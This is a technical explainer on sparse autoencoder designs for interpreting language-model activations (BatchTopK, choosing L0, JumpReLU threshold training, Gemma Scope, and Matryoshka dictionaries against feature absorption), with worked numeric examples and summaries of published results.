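TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, although tokens probably differ in how many features they contain. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation. They found that later tokens in a passage were harder to reconstruct, and suggested that their activations hold more features. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token, so the encoder keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens.

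Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens:

| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token B | 2, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 2, 0.3 | 2 |

Both methods keep four values, so the average L0 is 2. TopK has to drop the 3 from token A but keeps the 0.3 from token B, which may be only interference. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the correct strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, which is 9.05 for TopK and 0.14 for BatchTopK.

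This example also shows how using the same k for every token fails in practice. Complex tokens have large errors because strong latents fall outside the top k, while on simple tokens weak latents fire only to bring the count up to k. To check a TopK autoencoder for this problem, one can plot each token's error against its k-th largest pre-activation. If the problem is present, tokens with a higher k-th value should tend to have larger errors.

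The problem with sharing a budget is that which latents are active for a token depends on the other tokens in its batch. If token B shared a batch with a token whose pre-activations were 6, 5.5, 5.2 and 4.5, all four places would go to the other token and B would have no active latents. Training batches contain thousands of tokens, so the cut-off should vary much less than in this example. But a person inspecting a single sentence needs a result that doesn't depend on what other text was processed with it.

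Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest positive activation that survives in each of many batches and take the average:

```
θ = average over batches of (smallest positive activation kept)
```

In the example, the smallest value kept is 2. If two other batches gave 1.7 and 2.3, θ would be 2. A new token with pre-activations of 2.5, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4 would keep 2.5 and 2.1, regardless of the other tokens in its batch.

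With a fixed threshold, L0 is no longer guaranteed to equal k and can drift if the new text differs from the training text. Switching from batch selection to a threshold also noticeably reduces accuracy in some cross-layer transcoders. Comparing L0 and FVU on held-out text under both methods is a useful check, since a large difference means the threshold is a poor fit.

Adding a threshold to an ordinary TopK autoencoder doesn't achieve the same thing. Gao and colleagues found that the threshold did no better than TopK at an L0 below the training value, and worse above it. The autoencoder apparently benefits from a variable number of active latents only if it was trained with one.

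### Where BatchTopK helped

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B activations from a billion tokens, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK on both models and raised the language model's loss less, with minor exceptions across the GPT-2 dictionary sizes. BatchTopK activated only one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts were on the beginning-of-text token, which carries little information.

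The results against JumpReLU were less clear. BatchTopK did better on both measures for GPT-2 small. For Gemma 2 2B, it had lower squared error at every k, but it increased the model's loss less than JumpReLU only when k was 16. Lower reconstruction error therefore didn't reliably preserve more of the information Gemma used. Bussmann and colleagues plausibly expected BatchTopK's latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar, but they did not test interpretability.

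The more certain advantage over JumpReLU is that sparsity is easier to set. An experimenter can ask for an average of 32 active latents and get it on the first run, without searching over penalty weights, but still has to work out whether 32 is the right number.

### What happens when k is too low

A lower L0 gives a simpler description but a larger error, and researchers have usually treated the choice of value as a matter of taste. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that setting L0 too low also changes what the latents represent.

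Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, but it moved away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature's direction, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a little of the direction for Harry Potter with its sign reversed, because the two subjects seldom occur together.

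A case with two features shows why this lowers the error. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each has strength 1, and only one latent may fire. A latent that points exactly along the first feature is perfect when that feature is alone but misses the second one entirely when both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the latent to (0.83, 0.55) gives:

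```
first feature alone:  error 0.308
both features:        error 0.077
average:              0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154
```

The tilted latent has less than half the error, but it no longer represents either feature. An autoencoder with two latents could reduce the error to zero by using one for the first feature alone and the other for both features together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version. Suppose one latent fires while another feature is present but its latent is not among those kept. Tilting the active latent slightly towards the missing feature reduces the error in proportion to the tilt. On all other tokens, it adds error proportional to the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt reduces the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training will move away from it.

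The proof assumes an autoencoder with no biases and predicts a positive mixture whenever features occur together. In the trained toy autoencoders, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The biases probably explain the difference, because they can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so the latents capture only the correlated part.

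In a larger toy model, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, an L0 of 5 distorted every latent. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. At L0 = 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The wrong dictionary would therefore have looked better than the right one on a plot of error against L0. This is a more serious problem for the frontier than the lookup table of unlimited width, because it arises with an ordinary dictionary and a modest shortage of active latents.

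The mixing resembles feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features. Here the mixing can happen even when the dictionary is wide enough, because too few latents are allowed to fire.

### Choosing k

Nobody knows how many features are present in a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap. Two latents that each have a 0.3 component of one shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The proposed diagnostic averages this overlap over all pairs of latents, ignoring the sign:

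```
c_dec = average over pairs i, j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|
```

In the toy models, c_dec was lowest at or near the true L0. The team then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In these, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify a labelled concept, peaked at around the same L0. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

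The match with sparse probing is encouraging, but it covers only a few layers of two small models. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and its minimum fell somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using c_dec to rule out values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum. An exact optimum may not exist. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Chanin on synthetic data in which the L0 that gave the best decoder directions differed from the one that gave the most accurate firing patterns.

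A reasonable procedure for choosing k is as follows:

1. Fix the width of the dictionary first. A narrow dictionary represents fewer features and so needs a lower k. In the toy model with 50 features, dictionaries of 25 latents did best near an L0 of 7.6, down from 11.
2. Train autoencoders over a wide range, such as k = 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. Keep k well below the activation's dimension, and watch for latents that fire on a large share of tokens.
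3. Plot c_dec against k. Look for the point where it starts to climb steeply as k falls, and discard the values below that point.
4. Compare the remaining autoencoders on the task they are meant for, or on sparse probing if labelled data exist. If the scores are close, the smaller k is easier to inspect.
5. If k changes during training, start high and lower it. In the toy model, going from 20 down to 11 recovered the true features. Going from 2 up to 11 left many latents wrong, even after k had reached the right value.

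Step 4 can require a trade-off if k = 200 scores best, because inspection is easier at k = 50 and Gao and colleagues' token patterns also gave better results at a small k. Someone who picks 50 for these reasons should check whether important latents contain traces of related concepts before trusting their labels.

A single k may also suit some latents better than others. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2b, most decoder directions overlapped less with typical activations than they did at an L0 of 200, but a separate group of overlaps became very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the higher L0 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole dictionary, so it cannot correct this.

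Training with two values of L0 at once might make the results less sensitive to the choice of L0. In a toy experiment in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an SAE trained on the sum of a low-L0 loss and a high-L0 loss recovered the true features, but only when the high-L0 loss had a large enough weight. This is similar to Multi-TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for a different purpose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize c_dec. This worked very well in toy models, but it needed so much tuning on real language models that sweeping L0 manually is still more practical.

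## JumpReLU: learning a threshold for each latent

A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, whereas BatchTopK uses one threshold for the whole dictionary and sets it after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the design in *Jumping Ahead*, and Google DeepMind then used it for Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders.

A pre-activation u above the threshold θ passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero:

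```
JumpReLU(u) = u    if u > θ
              0    otherwise
```

With a threshold of 1, JumpReLU maps a pre-activation of 0.9 to 0 and leaves 1.1 unchanged. A ReLU with its bias lowered by 1 would also map 0.9 to 0, but it would reduce 1.1 to 0.1.

### When a jump beats a ReLU

A gated encoder with tied weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder because both of its paths use the same dot product w·x. For one latent (ignoring the decoder bias):

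```
gate opens when    w·x + c_gate > 0
magnitude          u = ρ(w·x) + c_mag,    where ρ = exp(r)
```

Multiplying the gate condition by ρ and substituting u shows that the gate opens exactly when u > c_mag − ρc_gate, where the right-hand side is the threshold θ. In the earlier gated example, with a gate bias of −0.8, a multiplier of 1 and no magnitude bias, θ is 0.8. If θ is negative, the ReLU on the magnitude path still sets negative values of u to zero, so the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU latent. The two designs can therefore compute the same things, but they differ in how they are trained.

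The toy case that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used for the gated design, where the dot products with and without the feature overlap, also shows what the jump adds. Suppose that the feature is present half the time and that the correct activation is then the dot product itself (and zero otherwise). The two ReLUs from that case and a jump compare as follows:

| Encoder | Fires when the feature is absent | Silent when the feature is present | Mean squared error |
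|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU starting at 0 | 50% | about 0% | 0.25 |
| ReLU starting at 1, weights doubled | 16% | 2% | 0.27 |
| Jump at 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.21 |

The jump fires as rarely as the stricter ReLU and has lower error than either ReLU. Nearly all of its remaining error comes from false firings, which pass at full strength. Its advantage depends on the overlap between the two distributions. If interference from other features produced only negative dot products, a ReLU starting at 0 would block all of it without distorting anything, and a jump would bring no benefit.

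### Training a threshold that has no gradient

JumpReLU autoencoders are trained with a penalty on L0 itself:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)
```

Each latent that fires now adds λ to the loss, however strongly it fires. In the earlier one-latent example, with an input of 3 and λ = 1, the L1 penalty made 2.5 the best activation. With the new penalty, the best activation is 3, which gives a loss of 1, compared with 9 if the latent doesn't fire. For an input of 0.8, the loss is lower if the latent doesn't fire (0.64) than if it does (1). The two losses are equal when the input is √λ, so the ideal threshold in this example is 1.

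Gradient descent cannot find that threshold directly. Suppose a latent's pre-activations on four tokens are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 2. Any threshold between 0.9 and 1.1 lets the same two values through, so moving it slightly changes neither the reconstruction nor L0. The gradient with respect to the threshold is therefore zero, even if the threshold is in the wrong place.

Averaged over all possible tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly. Raising a threshold from 1 to 1.01 silences the latent on the small share of tokens that fall between those values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this average loss:

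```
slope in θ = (average of I at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)
```

Here *I* is how much the squared error would rise if the latent were switched off on a token, and p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. If the latent's weakest firings reduce the error by less than λ on average, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold; if they reduce it by more, training lowers it. The threshold settles where the average reduction equals λ, so λ is the penalty for one active latent in units of squared error.

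To estimate this slope from a batch, the design uses a straight-through estimator. The autoencoder computes its output with the real step, but the gradient calculation replaces the step's slope with a substitute:

```
slope of the step in θ      →  −(1/ε) K((u − θ)/ε)
slope of JumpReLU(u) in θ   →  −(θ/ε) K((u − θ)/ε)
```

The kernel K determines how much each token counts, and ε is the kernel's bandwidth. The standard kernel is a rectangle, equal to 1 for tokens whose pre-activation is within ε/2 of the threshold and 0 for all others.

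For example, suppose θ = 1, λ = 1, ε = 0.2 and the batch has 1,000 tokens. Only tokens with pre-activations between 0.9 and 1.1 count. If there are 30 of them, the estimated density is 30/(1,000 × 0.2), or 0.15. If switching the latent off on those tokens would raise the squared error by 0.6 on average, the slope is (0.6 − 1) × 0.15 = −0.06, so gradient descent raises the threshold. Tokens at 0.3 or 5 have no influence, as they should, because changing the threshold slightly would not change the latent's output on them.

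The sparsity penalty sends no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, so these weights are trained only for reconstruction, as in TopK, while the thresholds control sparsity.

The bandwidth, ε, is the setting most likely to cause trouble. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways it can go wrong. If ε is too small, so few tokens fall in the window that the gradient is mostly noise, the thresholds fail to train and the autoencoder never becomes sparse. If ε is too large, tokens far from the threshold bias the gradient estimate, which gives good sparsity but worse reconstruction than necessary. If L0 stays high however large λ is, and the thresholds are still close to their starting values, the window is probably too narrow.

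A bandwidth of 0.001 worked across layers and sites, but only after the team rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Raw activations differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers, so without rescaling, the same bandwidth would be far too wide for some layers and far too narrow for others. Folding the scale factor into the weights, biases and thresholds after training lets users feed in raw activations.

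The kernel's shape matters much less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar frontiers with triangular, Gaussian and rectangular kernels. They start every threshold at 0.001 and keep it positive by training its logarithm. They also apply a ReLU to the pre-activations before the jump. This doesn't change the output, but it stops negative pre-activations from affecting the gradient when a threshold is so small that its window extends below zero.

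### JumpReLU against gated and TopK

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared all three designs on Gemma 2 9B, training them on 8 billion tokens at three layers and at three sites in each layer (the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs). They measured fidelity mainly by how much the language model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed consistently better than gated SAEs and only slightly better than TopK. The researchers call the design a mild improvement, which is fair. They got very similar results in preliminary runs on the Pythia models, but the paper does not present those results. JumpReLU and BatchTopK also perform nearly equally on synthetic data.

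Some of JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs may come from latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. JumpReLU had more of these than gated did, though no more than TopK. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but 0.06% of 131,000 is about 79 latents. If each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, 79 of them would add about 8 or more to an L0 that was below 100. A small group of hard-to-interpret latents could therefore take up a noticeable part of the average token's description.

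The researchers acknowledge that gated autoencoders might be close to the best frontier possible without high-frequency latents, in which case removing these latents from JumpReLU would also remove its advantage. But the comparison between the two architectures depends on the frequency cut-off. Gated autoencoders had about as many latents firing on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU, and considerably more when L0 was high.

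Five people then rated whether each of 405 latents, 135 from each design, mostly had a single meaning, answering yes, maybe or no. They saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, unlike the raters in the gated study. The ratings were similar across designs, but the study sampled only five latents from each autoencoder, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The automated test was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activations. The average correlation with the true activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between designs. Latents from an untrained autoencoder scored clearly worse, though still above zero. The model predicted activations on the same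 passages it had used to write the description, so an overly narrow description could still score well.

JumpReLU also took the least compute to train of the three, because it doesn't require the gated design's second decoder pass or TopK's partial sort. It had few dead latents even without resampling or an auxiliary loss, although dead latents are a problem in JumpReLU cross-layer transcoders.

### Why comparisons of gated and TopK disagree

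Published results disagree on whether TopK is better than gated. Anthropic found them about equal, while Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, TopK was better on the language model's loss but not on squared error. These experiments do not show why the results differ, but several differences in how researchers set up such comparisons could change the ranking.

Comparisons between the designs depend partly on whether they have equal widths or equal compute. In the gated SAE paper, the ReLU baseline had 50% more latents to match compute. *Jumping Ahead* gave every design the same width, which favours gated SAEs, since the designs that need less compute could have used the difference for extra latents. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, adding 50% more latents to an SAE with k = 32 and 131,072 latents would lower the FVU by about 3%, which is small but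 could reverse a narrow lead.

The choice of fidelity measure matters too, as the GPT-2 result shows. At a single site, loss recovered and the plain increase in loss always rank designs in the same order, because one is a linear function of the other. Across sites they can give opposite impressions. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report these results for two gated autoencoders:

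| Site | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 36.0 | 76.4% | 0.011 |
| Residual stream | 31.8 | 99.6% | 0.106 |

The residual-stream autoencoder raises the loss ten times as much as the MLP autoencoder but has a much higher loss-recovered score, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 30, while zeroing this MLP's output barely raises it. Averaging loss recovered over several sites therefore weights the same increase in loss very differently depending on the site.

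Dead latents are probably the largest source of confusion in these comparisons. The gated design's original loss needs resampling, and even with it about 40% of the latents died at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma-7B, no more than about 6% of gated latents were alive at the MLP output of layer 27, so a comparison there would be weak evidence about the design itself. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a gated version with Anthropic's revised L1 penalty, which removed the need for resampling. Its frontier was similar to the original's, so dead latents do not explain all of the gap between gated and JumpReLU. Still, a ranking is hard to trust without knowing what share of each baseline's latents are alive.

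### Reaching a chosen L0

With JumpReLU, as with gated autoencoders, the experimenter sets λ and learns L0 only after training. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues got an L0 of about 50 with λ = 0.0006. Since they had rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1, each latent's weakest firings had to reduce the squared error by about 0.06% of that mean to be worth keeping. λ therefore has a clear meaning, but the experimenter can't use it to predict how many latents will meet the same standard at another layer. Experimenters usually train autoencoders with a range of λ values and keep those with a useful L0.

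Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a penalty that aims for a target instead:

```
penalty = λ · (L0 / target − 1)²
```

With a target of 50, the penalty is zero at an L0 of 50, 0.04λ at 60 and λ at 100. It is 0.25λ at an L0 of 25, so it also pushes L0 up when too few latents fire. The gradients come from the same straight-through estimator. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, the trained autoencoders ended close to their targets and had a similar frontier to those trained with the ordinary penalty.

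As written, the formula applies to each token separately, so it discourages the number of active latents from varying between tokens. Allowing that variation is one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK. For example, two tokens with 30 and 70 active latents meet a target of 50 on average, but each receives a penalty of 0.16λ. Applying the formula to the batch's average L0 would avoid this. If per-token counts cluster tightly around the target after training, λ may be too large.

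Another option is a controller that measures L0 during training and raises or lowers λ to keep L0 near its target. This avoids the sweep but adds settings, such as how quickly the controller adjusts λ. L0 responds to a change in λ only after the thresholds have moved, so a controller that adjusts λ too quickly could overshoot.

### The Gemma Scope releases

Few researchers outside large companies can afford to train autoencoders on every layer of a model, so many use published ones. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It contains more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Training them took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

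| Gemma 2 model | Where | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Every layer, all three sites | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| 2B | Residual stream at selected layers | Up to 1 million |
| 2B | Transcoders for every MLP | 16,000 |
| 9B | Every layer, all three sites | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| 9B | Residual stream at selected layers | Up to 1 million |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | Residual stream at three layers | 16,000 and 131,000 |
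| 27B | Residual stream at three layers | 131,000 |

For the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the release includes SAEs at every power-of-two size from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, trained with matching penalties. Researchers can use them to study how latents split as the dictionary grows.

Most of the autoencoders were trained on base models, but they also work on the instruction-tuned 9B model. When the researchers used them to reconstruct activations from that model's own responses, its loss rose little, and only slightly more than with autoencoders trained on the tuned model. The difference in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. Someone studying those features would have reason to prefer the autoencoders trained on the tuned model.

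Reconstruction also varied with the type of text. It was best on mathematics exercises and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. Running everything in 16-bit precision made almost no difference, so it can be used to save memory when several autoencoders are loaded at once.

McDougall and colleagues followed this in 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models and uses a quadratic L0 penalty.

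### Does a more flexible activation function help?

JumpReLU has only one adjustable number per latent in its activation function. A more flexible function might reconstruct better, and Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, tested this by replacing the activation function with a learned ratio of two polynomials:

```
z = C_out · max(0, P(u / C_in) / Q(u / C_in))
```

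P has degree 9 and Q has degree 8. All latents share the same function, so the change adds only 20 parameters (18 coefficients and the two scales). The researchers started from published ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, chose coefficients that made the new function imitate the original activation function, and then fine-tuned everything while holding L0 almost constant.

Fine-tuning could lower the error even without a better activation function, so they also ran a control in which the function stayed fixed. These are the squared errors, multiplied by 100, for dictionaries of 4,096 latents at layer 8 of Pythia-160m:

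| Starting design | L0 | Before | Fine-tuned, function fixed | Fine-tuned, function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Starting from a plain ReLU, learning the activation function reduced the error by a third compared with the control. The learned function had a smooth jump near zero, much like the one JumpReLU has by design. The control kept the ReLU and was fine-tuned toward a target L0 without an L1 penalty. It hardly improved, which fits the toy case.

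The learned function's extra flexibility helped little in designs that already had a jump, lowering the error by about 1.5% for JumpReLU and 4% for TopK relative to the control. Across 36 JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the error in 27 and raised it slightly in seven. Yin and colleagues found larger relative gains at high L0, where there was little error left to remove. The biggest gain for JumpReLU, 50%, came from an autoencoder with fewer than 2% of its latents alive.

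The experiment may understate what a flexible function can do. Fine-tuning used only about 4% as many tokens as the original training and began from weights already adapted to a jump, so training from scratch might find a better combination. Yin and colleagues did not study whether the latents became easier to interpret. Their only related check was on one ReLU autoencoder, where a classifier trained on the whole dictionary was about as accurate as before (93.71% against 93.69%).

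## Matryoshka autoencoders: nested dictionaries against feature absorption

Feature absorption is a fault of sparse autoencoders that has little to do with the activation function. It occurs when a general latent doesn't activate on certain inputs because a more specific latent represents its direction instead. Longer training doesn't fix this, because absorption increases sparsity without raising the reconstruction error. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) changes the loss to penalize absorption.

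### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one as the dictionary widens. Absorption is a variant of this. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a Gemma Scope dictionary had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Someone who finds both latents has lost little. A dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general is worse, because the language model may use the general category.

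With absorption, the general latent survives but has exceptions. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular directions s and n, each of length 1. The activation for "snake" is then s + n. The activation for "sun" is just s, if we ignore the features specific to that word. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latent 1 adds | Latent 2 adds | Active on "sun" | Active on "snake" | L0 on "snake" |
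|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | n | Latent 1 | Both | 2 |
| Absorbed | s | s + n | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | 1 |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser and has the same error, so the training objective favours it. Latent 1 now means "starts with S, unless the word is snake". Someone who looked only at the examples where it fires would probably label it "starts with S" and miss the exception.

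Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1:

```
latent 1:     encoder s − δn,   decoder s
latent 2:     encoder n,        decoder n + δs
on "snake":   z₁ = 1 − δ,       z₂ = 1
```

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the sum of the latent activations falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises, so an L1 penalty favours more absorption throughout. The proof allows the decoder directions to grow longer. If they must have length 1, z₂ rises to compensate, but the sum still falls steadily, from 2 to about 1.41.

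TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but their limit on active latents can still encourage absorption. Full absorption leaves one latent inactive, so another can activate in its place and reduce the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found the same absorption pattern in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on a toy model.

Their main toy model had four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four correctly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the second feature's latent absorbed the first feature's direction, while the two independent features were unaffected.

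Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied a little, its latent still fired at 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, but did not fire when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs containing both. A latent that fires much more weakly than expected on certain inputs may therefore be a sign of absorption.

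### Finding absorption in real dictionaries

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a general feature whose correct value they know for every token, so Chanin and colleagues used first letters. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation, to identify the letter. They then compared the probe with the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries.

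In one dictionary at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so the two latents contributed similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction when they fired.

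Chanin and colleagues then set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from this latent before zeroing it, the effect nearly disappeared. This is good evidence that the model used the absorbed component to identify the letter.

To count such cases, the researchers used the following procedure for each letter:

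1. Find the latents that detect the letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Each added latent counts as a split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. On those tokens, find the latent whose removal most reduces the preference for the correct letter. Count the token as absorbed if this latent points slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 logit, the unit of the model's raw output scores.
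4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets of L1 and TopK autoencoders for other models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot between letters. Adjusting L0 didn't give reliable letter detectors, because the latents missed many words at low L0 and had many false alarms at high L0.

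The procedure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to a later token, and changing the original token has little effect. First letters also form an unusually strict hierarchy, since "snake" always starts with S, so absorption rates for looser categories could be quite different.

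### How the nested loss works

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, divides its latents into ordered groups. It must reconstruct the activation from the first group alone, then from the first two groups, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Each of these nested parts is a prefix, and the loss adds up their errors:

```
loss = Σ over prefix sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²  +  auxiliary loss for dead latents
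x̂ₘ   = reconstruction from the first m latents only, plus the decoder bias
```

For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK selects the active latents once from the whole dictionary. The decoder then adds the contributions from the group of latents that each prefix adds, producing five successive reconstructions, each with its own error. The first group affects all five errors and the last affects only one, so early latents tend to represent general features that help on many tokens.

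In the smallest version of the "snake" example, the short prefix contains only latent 1 and the full dictionary contains both latents. The squared errors on "snake" are:

| Dictionary | Latent 1 alone | Both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With separate latents, the short prefix reconstructs the first-letter direction and misses only n. With absorption, latent 1 is inactive, so the short prefix misses both directions. Absorption still frees a place for another latent, but now lowers the loss only if that latent reduces the summed error by more than 1.

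The nested loss discourages absorption between groups but not within them. If "starts with S" is in the first of five groups and "snake" is in the last, four prefixes contain only the general latent, and absorption adds 4 to the loss. If both latents are in the same group, every prefix contains either both or neither, so absorption adds nothing to the loss, just as in an ordinary autoencoder.

The loss also works with other activation functions. Bussmann and colleagues used a ReLU in their toy experiment, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries as JumpReLU autoencoders trained with an additional Matryoshka loss.

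### What the nested loss gained and lost

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with a tree of features, in which a child feature could occur only with its parent. They compared an ordinary autoencoder with a Matryoshka one, giving each as many latents as there were features. Parent latents in the ordinary autoencoder did not fire when their children did, while those in the Matryoshka autoencoder kept firing, and its learned directions matched the true ones with only small overlaps. This shows that the loss works as intended when the dictionary has the right width, which nobody can guarantee for a language model.

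The second test used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and had separate latents for individual names. The example is persuasive, but the researchers chose it to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

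The main test was on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The team trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, with the same data order and settings as the ordinary autoencoders they compared them with. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
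| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The difference in reconstruction is far too small to explain the fall in absorption. The loss in accuracy is modest, though it looks larger when measured as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which rises from 28% to 30%, a relative increase of about 7%. At higher L0, the two designs had similar effects on the language model's loss. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses. That would explain the result, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

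*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes an earlier run at layer 8, in which absorption rates were about 0.03 for Matryoshka and 0.29 for the largest BatchTopK dictionary. Absorption rose sharply with width in the BatchTopK dictionaries but stayed low in the Matryoshka ones. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka is also the exception on SAEBench, where absorption otherwise increases with dictionary width.

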